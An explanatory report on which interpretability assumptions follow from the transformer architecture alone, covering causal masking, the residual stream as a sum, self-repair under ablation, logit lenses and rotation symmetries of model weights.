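# Which interpretability assumptions follow from the transformer architecture alone

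## The parts of a transformer and four kinds of claim about them

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Nearly every large language model is a transformer or a close relative of one. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside such a network to work out how it produces its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how a model will act in new situations. Both goals call for findings that apply beyond the model they came from. Some findings do, because they follow from how the network's parts fit together and can be proved for every model of that design. Others depend on what training happened to produce.

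### The computation, part by part

A language model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{text})=P(t_1)\,P(t_2\mid t_1)\,P(t_3\mid t_1,t_2)\cdots P(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1}).$$

The decoder-only transformer, used in GPT-style models, computes all these factors with one stack of $L$ layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando et al., 2024) uses row vectors, which stand to the left of the matrices that transform them. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), which gives full pseudocode, uses column vectors, so every matrix there is transposed.

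The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one row $e_t$ of $d$ numbers for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The computation at position $i$ starts from

$$x_i^0 = e_{t_i} + p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is a vector that encodes the position. GPT-2 learned these position vectors. Most recent models leave $p_i$ out and rotate vectors inside the attention step by an angle that depends on position.

Each layer then adds a vector to the one at each position. We call the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ $x_i^l$. This running total is the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes it as a channel through which all layers communicate.

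Before a layer reads the stream, normalization rescales it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu(z)$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ entry by entry:

$$N(z)=\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

RMSNorm, the usual choice today, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Most models normalize before each block, and the equations below assume that placement. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that OLMo 2 instead normalizes after each block, and Gemma 3 normalizes both before and after.

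Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has $H$ attention heads, each with its own matrices. With $u_j=N(x_j^{l-1})$, a head scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$ and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$s_{i,j}=\frac{u_iW_Q\,(u_jW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad a_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(s_{i,j})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(s_{i,k})}.$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, and the step from scores to weights is the softmax function. The heads then add their weighted averages to the stream:

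$$x_i^{\text{mid},l}=x_i^{l-1}+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\le i}a^{h}_{i,j}\,u_jW^{h}_{OV},\qquad W^h_{OV}=W^h_VW^h_O.$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head takes information from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies.

The MLP, or feedforward block, works on one position at a time:

$$x_i^l=x_i^{\text{mid},l}+g\big(N(x_i^{\text{mid},l})\,W_{\text{in}}\big)W_{\text{out}}.$$

The function $g$ is nonlinear and acts on each number separately; its outputs are the model's neurons. After the last layer the unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

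$$y_i=N(x_i^L)\,W_U,\qquad P(t_{i+1}=v\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)=\operatorname{softmax}(y_i)_v.$$

To generate text, a program samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

### Causal masking

The restriction to $j\le i$ in the attention sums is the causal mask. Training depends on it because the model predicts every token of a training text in parallel, and without the mask the computation at position $i$ could copy token $i+1$.

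With the mask in place, $x_i^l$ depends only on the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_i$, whatever the weights are. The proof is by induction over layers. The initial vector $x_i^0$ depends only on $t_i$ and the position. If the vector at each position $j$ after layer $l-1$ depends only on tokens up to $j$, the same holds after layer $l$. A head at position $i$ computes its scores, denominator and average using only vectors from positions $j\le i$, so no later token enters. Normalization and the MLP act on each position separately, so they don't introduce later tokens either. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the same argument in terms of sets, by noting that each position depends on a union of nested prefixes, which is just the longest of them.

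Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026), in *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*, call this property prefix invariance. If two inputs agree up to position $t$, their outputs up to $t$ also agree, whatever follows. Interpreters can therefore answer some questions before running any experiment. For example, if a classifier can identify the topic of the next sentence from a vector in the current one, the vector must contain a prediction, because the later words could not have affected it. Prefix invariance also lets software store and reuse intermediate results for old tokens during generation, since new tokens cannot change them.

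The mask makes information flow one way, so the first token can influence every later position, while the last token can influence only its own. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this with a directed graph and calls a bias of attention toward earlier positions inevitable. The asymmetry of reach is a theorem, but the bias is a weaker claim because some weights make a head put almost all its attention on the current token.

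A proof of this kind concerns real numbers, but computers round their results. Patel and colleagues examined MXFP8, an eight-bit format that recent NVIDIA chips multiply quickly. It stores numbers in groups of 32 with one shared scale, and in the stock implementation of attention, each group of entries from the value vectors spans 32 consecutive tokens. A future token can therefore change the scale, and with it the rounding of a number that the mask lets through. In their worked example, every value is zero except for $2^{-20}$ at position 32. Changing the masked value at position 55 from 0 to 1 raises the shared scale from $2^{-28}$ to $2^{-8}$. The value at position 32 is now less than half the smallest positive number the format can hold at that scale, so it rounds to zero. The output at position 47 then drops from $2^{-20}/48$ to zero, even though position 47 gives no attention to position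 55.

Patel and colleagues found the effect in two released Qwen3 models. In a deliberately harsh test, they multiplied the future values by 1,024, which changed the logits at every earlier position that shared a group with them. With BF16, a 16-bit format, not one bit changed. A milder test used ordinary text and compared the prediction from a full sequence with the prediction from its prefix alone. The most likely next token differed in 0.39% to 0.50% of cases under stock MXFP8 and in 0.013% to 0.059% under BF16, where the differences come from rounding in a different order for inputs of different length. Setting the MXFP8 scales from only the visible tokens brought the rate down to about the BF16 level. The guarantee therefore holds for the equations, but whether a given chip computes those equations has to be tested separately.

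### What the tools do

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability methods by whether they start from the network or from a concept. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and try to work out what each piece does. In concept-based work, they choose a concept and look for the pieces that correspond to it.

The most common concept-based tool is the probe, a small, often linear classifier trained to read a property from $x_i^l$, such as the language of the text or whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that $x_i^l$ contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues list this gap among the field's open problems.

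The logit lens applies the model's output step to a middle layer. It computes $\operatorname{softmax}(N(x_i^l)W_U)$ for some $l<L$, which is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches one feature, a property of the input that the model represents.

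Two other tools, activation patching and steering, intervene in the model's computation. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. A large change is evidence that the activation carries something the output depends on. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream during generation to push the model's behavior in some direction. In chain-of-thought reading, a person or a second model looks for signs of trouble in the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, without using the activations.

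All of these methods rest on assumptions, some of them easy to miss. The logit lens assumes that middle layers write in roughly the same coordinates as the last one. Chain-of-thought reading assumes that the written reasoning is related to the computation that produced the answer. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), sparse autoencoders implicitly treat the concepts at successive positions as independent, although language model activations have a great deal of structure over time. An interpreter can't avoid such assumptions by reading the architecture's own parts one at a time, because individual neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues report.

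### Four kinds of claim

Assumptions differ in what stands behind them. Let $\theta$ be the full list of a model's weights.

An exact property, such as prefix invariance, holds for every $\theta$ of a given architecture. If one choice of weights and one pair of inputs violated prefix invariance, they would refute it, and its proof would have to contain an error. The MXFP8 result does not refute it, because attention with shared rounding scales is a different function from the one in the equations.

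A generic property holds for all $\theta$ except a set of measure zero, which weights drawn at random from any continuous distribution miss with probability one. For example, it is a generic property that no two tokens have the same embedding vector, because two rows of $W_E$ coincide only if $d$ separate equations hold at once. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts generically lead to different final states, and mentions a model built by hand with two identical embeddings as an exception. Such an exception would refute an exact claim but not a generic one, which is false only if the property fails on a set of weights with positive volume.

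A generic claim does not automatically apply to trained weights, because training does not draw weights at random. A further argument has to show that training avoids the exceptional set, and Nikolaou and colleagues give one for gradient descent. Rounding is a harder problem, because the weight settings that a computer can store in a fixed format form a finite set, and every finite set has measure zero. Strictly, then, the theorem proves nothing about any stored model, though it remains a good guide to what to expect.

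A conditional property holds for every $\theta$ that also meets a stated condition, such as performing a task or reaching a training optimum. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This model has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. Every model of this design that reaches the optimum will therefore show these statistics. A counterexample would have to reach the optimum without showing them, so an untrained model with random outputs would not count.

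An empirical regularity is a pattern observed in trained models but not proven to be necessary. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend to the previous token. He tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. In all four sizes, this attention tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, and it developed in nearly the same way across seeds of the same size. It emerged somewhat earlier in larger models. The layer in which the heads appeared varied more.

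The transformer equations don't guarantee this regularity. If $W_Q$ is zero, for example, every head spreads its attention evenly over all visible positions. The evidence for the regularity comes from the sample of models studied, which also determines its scope. A Pythia seed without such a head would be direct evidence against it, while a model from another family without one would show only that the pattern doesn't extend to that model.

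### What belongs to the architecture

"Architecture" here means the equations with the weights unspecified. Trott identifies a trained model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. In this report, the list also includes the training objective and the optimizer. A claim follows from the architecture alone if it holds for every choice of the other four.

Causal masking shows the difference, because a developer could try to get the same property by training. They could remove the mask and add a penalty to the loss whenever a prediction uses later tokens. This would enforce the property only on the training texts, and only as far as the optimizer reduced the penalty. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports this pattern in controlled experiments with other constraints. Constraints in the loss held approximately and only on the training distribution, while constraints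 in the architecture held for all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

Published claims sometimes blur this distinction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) presents the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models store features as directions or linear subspaces, as a necessary consequence of the architecture. But its theorem assumes that a linear map can already recover the feature from the model's state in every context. Which features meet that condition depends on training, so linear representation is a conditional property.

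Other guarantees don't require a full transformer. The induction for prefix invariance assumes only that no layer uses later positions, so it also covers recurrent networks and causal convolutions. If a network's layers add their outputs to a running total, its state is a sum of those outputs, whatever the layers are. This generality is useful because designs change. Raschka found the models of 2024 and 2025 surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2, apart from refinements such as rotary positions and, in many of them, mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs.

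The entries for November 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* depart further. Tencent's Hy4 carries four residual streams, and GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses softmax attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a linear variant in the other 69, so a theorem about softmax weights applies to about a quarter of its layers. Prefix invariance holds in all of these models as long as no component uses information from later positions.

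Trott asks what justifies carrying a finding from one model to another, and sometimes the equations show that nothing does. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads, along with all their matrices, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the third head in some layer of one model to do what the third head does in a retrained copy. Most findings are harder to judge. A probe that detects deception in one model, or a dictionary of features that describes it well, rests on several assumptions, some of which the architecture guarantees and some of which researchers have only observed. The finding carries over to another model only as far as those assumptions hold there, so we need to know which of each tool's assumptions a change of weights, training or design could break.

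## The residual stream as a sum of layer outputs

In a standard transformer, attention heads and MLPs change the residual stream only by adding vectors to it. If head $h$ in layer $l$ adds $c_i^{l,h}$ at position $i$, and the MLP in that layer adds $m_i^l$, the final vector is

$$x_i^L=x_i^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}c_i^{l,h}+m_i^l\Big).$$

The sum is exact because it comes from substituting each layer's equation into the next. If a model normalizes each block's output before adding it, the terms of the sum are the normalized outputs.

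Each head has its own term in the sum, though this is less obvious because software usually joins the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result as running the heads separately and adding their outputs. A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, and an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons.

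For a model with one attention layer, no MLP and no normalization, Elhage and colleagues carry the sum all the way from input tokens to logits:

$$y_i=e_{t_i}W_U+\sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}a^h_{i,j}\,e_{t_j}W^h_{OV}W_U.$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output. Each of the others is a path from some token $t_j$ through one head. In deeper attention-only models, the number of paths multiplies with every layer, but the expansion still works if the attention weights are held fixed. It fails at an MLP, because a nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the function's values on each term. In a full transformer, the decomposition therefore identifies the component that wrote each vector, but not where that component got its information.

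### Attributing a logit to components

The last step divides the final vector by a scale $\sigma$ and multiplies it by the unembedding. With RMSNorm, and with the learned gain absorbed into $W_U$, the logit of token $v$ is

$$y_{i,v}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(x_i^0+\sum_{l,h}c_i^{l,h}+\sum_l m_i^l\Big)\cdot w_v,$$

where $w_v$ is the column of $W_U$ for that token. Each component's share is its own vector times $w_v$, divided by $\sigma$. Interpreters call this direct logit attribution.

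Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the token "Mary" has $w_v=(5,0)$. Three components write to the last position:

| Component | Vector added | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Attention head | (8, 0) | 8 |
| MLP | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 7 |

The root mean square of (7, 1) is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2}=5$, so each contribution is five times the first coordinate, divided by five.

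If we deleted the head and nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 8, to −1. But the MLP runs after the head and may depend on its output. Suppose the MLP is a single neuron that is active only when the first coordinate of its input exceeds the second. Without the head, the two coordinates are equal, so the neuron is inactive and its contribution of −2 disappears. The final vector is then (1, 1), with a root mean square of 1, and the logit is 5. Deleting a component that contributed 8 has lowered the logit by only 2. The MLP accounts for 2 of the difference of 6, and the smaller root mean square accounts for the other 4.

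*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the two measurements in terms of causal inference. The direct effect of a component is the change in the output when that component changes and all others keep their values. The total effect also includes the effect of later components responding to that change. For any weights, attribution gives the direct effect of setting a component to zero with the scale held fixed. The total effect depends on what the later layers have learned, and the sum does not limit how far the two effects can differ.

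### What happens when a component is removed

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of input. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's leading candidate, lowered it less.

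For middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, where the relation was closest, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the cause of the self-repair here, as an earlier explanation had proposed for such effects.

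*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies single heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. Over a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair on average, though the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a head improved the prediction.

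Part of the repair came from the final normalization. Pythia runs the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so only the normalization comes after a head in the last layer, and Rushing and Nanda found repair for heads in that layer too. They roughly estimate that normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair. Another part came from small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's output and did so less when the head was removed, like the neuron in the example above.

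Researchers disagree about whether self-repair also involves previously idle components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads copy the right name. The margin between the two names was originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

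Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. Both can have the same activation, the same output derivative and no effect when removed alone. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head, first with the three main heads present and then with them gone, and ranks heads by how much the effect increases. The ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best attribution method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

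Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They took four models that judge statements true or false, found the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict, and varied that signal in steps. A component that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contribution $E$ of most downstream directions followed a straight line,

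$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda=1$ is the intact model and $\lambda=0$ removes the signal. The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 directions, and for 52 of those it was negative, so they opposed the signal. On this account, ablation releases an opposition that was there all along. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in these tests, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

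The two accounts can be reconciled. If "own" equals $-\gamma$, a component contributes nothing at $\lambda=1$ and becomes helpful as the signal fades. It would look dormant to Gong and colleagues but still lie on the line. The figure of 52 out of 68 is not an estimate for models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They fitted the line only within the natural range of the signal, and the response levelled off beyond it.

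The amount of repair also changes with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split the difference between the loss in damaged heads' direct contribution and the drop in the model's output into three parts: weaker effects from heads that suppress the answer, changes in all other components, and normalization. In one test, they damaged ten heads of Pythia-410M by rounding their weights coarsely. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

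They then compared six Pythia models on the same name-completion task, removing heads worth 0.5 logits in each. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits and ended slightly above its starting point. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the output still lost 0.38 of the 0.5 logits. Holding the backups at their normal values made that loss worse, so they still mattered, but their net effect was small. All six models were trained on the same data in the same order. An ablation result from a small model is therefore weak evidence about a larger one, even within one family, though this comparison covers only one kind of sentence.

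Layers also partly cancel each other's outputs when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add. In five of seven model families, neighboring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Unrelated vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine very close to zero. When one layer's output was doubled, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Some directions were almost completely cancelled, while others were reinforced.

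OLMo 7B learns this cancellation during training. It showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but the cancellation had begun to appear by 21%. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it. Elhage and colleagues had noted that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and had seen hints of neurons that do this. If deletion is this common, a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer's output may describe vectors that the next layer removes. Similarly, a large contribution in an attribution table can be nearly canceled by another contribution.

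### Reading the stream before the last layer

The logit lens applies the output step to the partial sum at layer $l$. With the final scale $\sigma$ held fixed, $x_i^lW_U/\sigma$ is exactly the sum of all direct contributions up to layer $l$. In practice the lens usually recomputes the scale at each layer, which multiplies all the logits at that layer by a common factor.

Reading the result as the model's prediction so far also requires middle layers to use the same coordinates as the output layer, which the architecture does not guarantee. It gives every layer vectors of the same length, but the training loss depends only on the final output. An early layer can therefore write "Mary" in a direction that $W_U$ maps to unrelated words, provided a later layer reads that direction and writes the one that $W_U$ maps to "Mary". The lens would then show unrelated words at the early layer, even though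 the residual stream already encoded the answer.

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It passes a layer's vector through an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) learned for that layer, then applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding. McGrath and colleagues explain that the learned map is meant to bring the lens's predictions closer to the model's true outputs. The need for this correction is evidence that the coordinates drift with depth. But a learned map, like a probe, can also pick up correlations that the model itself does not use.

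Even where the logit lens gives sensible words, how its output changes with depth varies between models. In the name-completion task, Gupta and colleagues found that the preference for the right name was stronger at a middle layer than at the output in the four smaller Pythia models, but strongest at the output in the two largest. The size of the mid-layer peak also depended on how they normalized the intermediate vectors. A rule such as "the model's answer is fixed once the lens shows it" would therefore have to be tested separately for each model and each version of the lens.

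### An exact linear map for one input

The sum attributes the output to components, while *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) attributes it to input tokens, exactly and for full-sized models. The method works because each nonlinear step in many current models can be written as $A(x)\,x$, where $A(x)$ is a matrix whose entries depend on the input. RMSNorm divides $x$ by a number computed from $x$. Attention averages linearly transformed vectors, with weights computed from those same vectors. Activation functions such as Swish multiply $x$ by a gate between 0 and 1.

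Golden runs the model on a prompt, records all these scales, weights and gates, and then treats them as constants. Every step is now linear, and so is the whole network:

$$\hat y=\sum_i x_i^0J_i.$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's output vector before the unembedding, and each input token has its own matrix $J_i$. For models up to Qwen 3 14B, this formula reproduced the output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. The method requires layers without bias terms, since a bias would add a constant that no linear map can produce.

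The map is valid only for the prompt that produced it. For example, Swish on a single number is $f(x)=x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x=2$ the gate is 0.881, so the frozen map is $0.881x$, which gives the right value, 1.76. At $x=-2$ the frozen map gives −1.76, but the true value is −0.24. Even very close to 2, the frozen map has a slope of 0.88 instead of 1.09 because it leaves out the change in the gate. Golden reports the same for whole models, where the reconstruction is accurate at the chosen input but not in its neighborhood.

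Exact reconstruction by itself also proves little, because for any nonzero vector and any desired output, some matrix maps the vector to the output. Golden's matrices are more informative than an arbitrary choice because they come from the network's own gates and attention weights. Golden observed in trained models that, for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions dominated and decoded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The matrices can show how a model combined the tokens of a prompt it has processed, but not what it would do if one of those tokens were different.

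### Designs that change the sum

Some recent designs replace the plain addition on which all this rests. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describe an earlier design called Hyper-Connections, which carries $n$ parallel streams and mixes them at every step. If the rows of $X_k$ are the streams after block $k$, where a block is an attention or MLP step, then

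$$X_k=A_kX_{k-1}+b_k^{\top}F_k(r_kX_{k-1}).$$

The row vector $r_k$ combines the streams into one input for the block $F_k$, $b_k$ distributes the output among the streams, and the $n\times n$ matrix $A_k$ mixes what was already there. After $K$ blocks,

$$X_K=A_K\cdots A_1X_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_K\cdots A_{k+1}\,b_k^{\top}F_k.$$

This is still an exact sum, with one term per block. But each block's output now passes through all the later mixing matrices, which depend partly on the input. An interpreter has to record those matrices for every token, and can no longer assume that a block's output reaches the end unchanged. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues found that the combined mixing could amplify a signal by a factor of up to about 3,000, which made training unstable.

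DeepSeek's version requires the entries of each $A_k$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. This has a useful consequence for attribution. When the columns sum to one, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. Adding up the streams therefore gives back an ordinary residual stream,

$$s_k=s_{k-1}+\beta_kF_k,$$

where $\beta_k$ is the sum of the entries of $b_k$. If the output step reads this total, direct logit attribution works as before, with one extra factor per block. The software enforces the constraint only approximately, by rescaling rows and columns 20 times, and the combined gain reached about 1.6 where the exact constraint would give 1.

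Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, removes the running total. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) contrasts it with the ordinary stream, which adds all outputs with fixed coefficients of one. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), each block in the new design computes its own weighted average of the embedding $v_0$ and all earlier outputs $v_1,\dots,v_{k-1}$:

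$$z_k=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\alpha_{k,i}v_i,\qquad \alpha_{k,i}=\frac{\exp(q_k\cdot\text{RMSNorm}(v_i))}{\sum_{j<k}\exp(q_k\cdot\text{RMSNorm}(v_j))}.$$

The vector $q_k$ is learned, and the weights differ from token to token. A variant that needs fewer resources adds outputs as usual within groups and takes the weighted average over the groups. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses this variant with groups of eight blocks.

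Each block still reads an exact weighted sum of earlier outputs, but the weights can differ between blocks, so there is no single vector at layer $l$ to which an interpreter could apply the logit lens. A later block also doesn't need to write an opposing vector to suppress an earlier output, because it can give that output a small weight. In an ordinary stream, replacing an output with zeros is the same as leaving it out. Here a vector of zeros gets a score of zero, and since $\exp(0)=1$, it still receives a share of the weight. Zeroing one output therefore generally changes the weights on all the others, even before any later block's output changes.

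## Which coordinates carry meaning

Because the residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, we can tell which component wrote each vector in it, but not how to read the $d$ numbers that make up the vector. In most transformers, we can change all these numbers, along with the weights that read and write them, and still get exactly the same outputs. The architecture alone therefore gives no reason to expect a single coordinate to store, say, the language of the text.

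### Rotating the stream

Let $R$ be an orthogonal $d\times d$ matrix, which means that $RR^\top=I$. Multiplying by $R$ rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Suppose the model uses RMSNorm without a learned gain, so that $N(z)$ is just $z$ divided by its root mean square. Since $zR$ has the same length as $z$,

$$N(zR)=N(z)R.$$

Now multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the right, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$ on the left:

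$$W_E\to W_ER,\quad W_O\to W_OR,\quad W_{\text{out}}\to W_{\text{out}}R,$$

$$W_Q,W_K,W_V,W_{\text{in}},W_U\to R^\top W_Q,\;R^\top W_K,\;R^\top W_V,\;R^\top W_{\text{in}},\;R^\top W_U.$$

The stream starts at $x^0R$ instead of $x^0$. The first block computes $N(x^0R)R^\top W=N(x^0)W$, as before, so its attention weights are unchanged. It then multiplies its output by $R$, so the new stream is still the old one times $R$. The same holds for every later block, and $R^\top W_U$ cancels the rotation at the end. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proves this for all transformers connected by RMSNorm and calls it computational invariance.

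Real models usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$, an operation that does not commute with most rotations. But a matrix $W$ always multiplies the normalized vector next, so we can replace $W$ by $\operatorname{diag}(\gamma)W$ and set the gains to one.

LayerNorm needs one more step because it subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by $M=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1^\top\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the row vector of ones. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al.) applies $M$ to the embedding and to everything the blocks add to the residual stream. The mean of the stream is then always zero, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm.

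This folding fails in a model like OLMo 2, which normalizes after each block. The model applies the gain right before adding the result to the stream, with no matrix in between to absorb it. Rotating such a model would require an extra matrix at that point, so its equations do distinguish the coordinates, though only through the gains.

We can check the rotation by hand on the earlier two-dimensional example with the token "Mary". Take

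$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Original vector | Rotated vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 |
| Attention head | (8, 0) | (4.8, 6.4) | 8 |
| MLP | (−2, 0) | (−1.2, −1.6) | −2 |
| Total | (7, 1) | (3.4, 6.2) | 7 |
| Unembedding of "Mary" | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | |

The root mean square of the total is still 5, and the logit is $(3.4\cdot3+6.2\cdot4)/5=7$, as before. Direct logit attribution therefore gives the same answer in both models. But in the original model only the first coordinate affects the logit of "Mary", while in the rotated model both do. A claim that the first coordinate stores "Mary" would be true only of the original model, although both models compute the same function.

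### Rotations of real models

Engineers use this freedom to compress models. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates Llama 2 models to store their numbers in fewer bits. In these models a few stream coordinates are much larger than the rest, which makes rounding errors large. If the largest entry of a vector is 70 and the format has only seven steps on each side of zero, each step has to be 10, and every entry between -5 and 5 becomes zero. A rotation that spreads the 70 evenly over 4,096 coordinates turns it into entries of about 1.1.

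The rotation itself does not change the output, apart from floating-point error. When Ashkboos and colleagues also rounded the rotated models to eight bits, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 5.47 to 5.50 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.32 to 3.33 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

SliceGPT rotates the residual stream so that its coordinates align with the directions of greatest variance, then deletes the coordinates with the least. Because those directions differed from block to block, the method uses a different rotation for each block and adds a matrix to the residual connection to convert between them. Slicing away 10% of Llama 2 7B raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 5.89. When Ashkboos and colleagues instead deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norms, without rotating first, perplexity rose into the thousands after a few deletions.

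### Inside heads and MLPs

An attention head has its own internal coordinates, and these are even less constrained. Its weights affect the output only through the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$. For any invertible $d_h\times d_h$ matrices $A$ and $B$,

$$(W_QA)(W_KA^{-\top})^\top=W_QW_K^\top,\qquad (W_VB)(B^{-1}W_O)=W_VW_O.$$

A single entry of a query, key or value vector therefore has no fixed meaning in this basic form of attention. When several query heads share one set of keys and values, they must also share the change of basis, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes for values.

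These symmetries are exact for all weights, but some weights have additional ones. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) cites a theorem for attention without rotary positions. If all the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same $W_QW_K^\top$, then any two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by such changes of basis and a reordering of heads. The weights that fail these conditions have measure zero. For example, two heads with the same $W_QW_K^\top$ have identical attention weights, so we could move part of one head's $W_{OV}$ to the other without changing the sum of their outputs.

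Rotary position encoding removes most of the freedom on the query–key side. It rotates pairs of entries within each query and key vector, at a different speed for each pair. The score becomes $q_i\Theta_{i-j}k_j^\top$, where $\Theta_{i-j}$ contains all these rotations, so $A$ must commute with $\Theta_{i-j}$ for every distance. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. For a head of width 128, the number of free parameters in $A$ falls from $128^2=16{,}384$ to 128. The architecture therefore supports claims about one of these pairs, though still not about a single entry of a query vector. Rotary encoding doesn't reduce the freedom on the value–output side.

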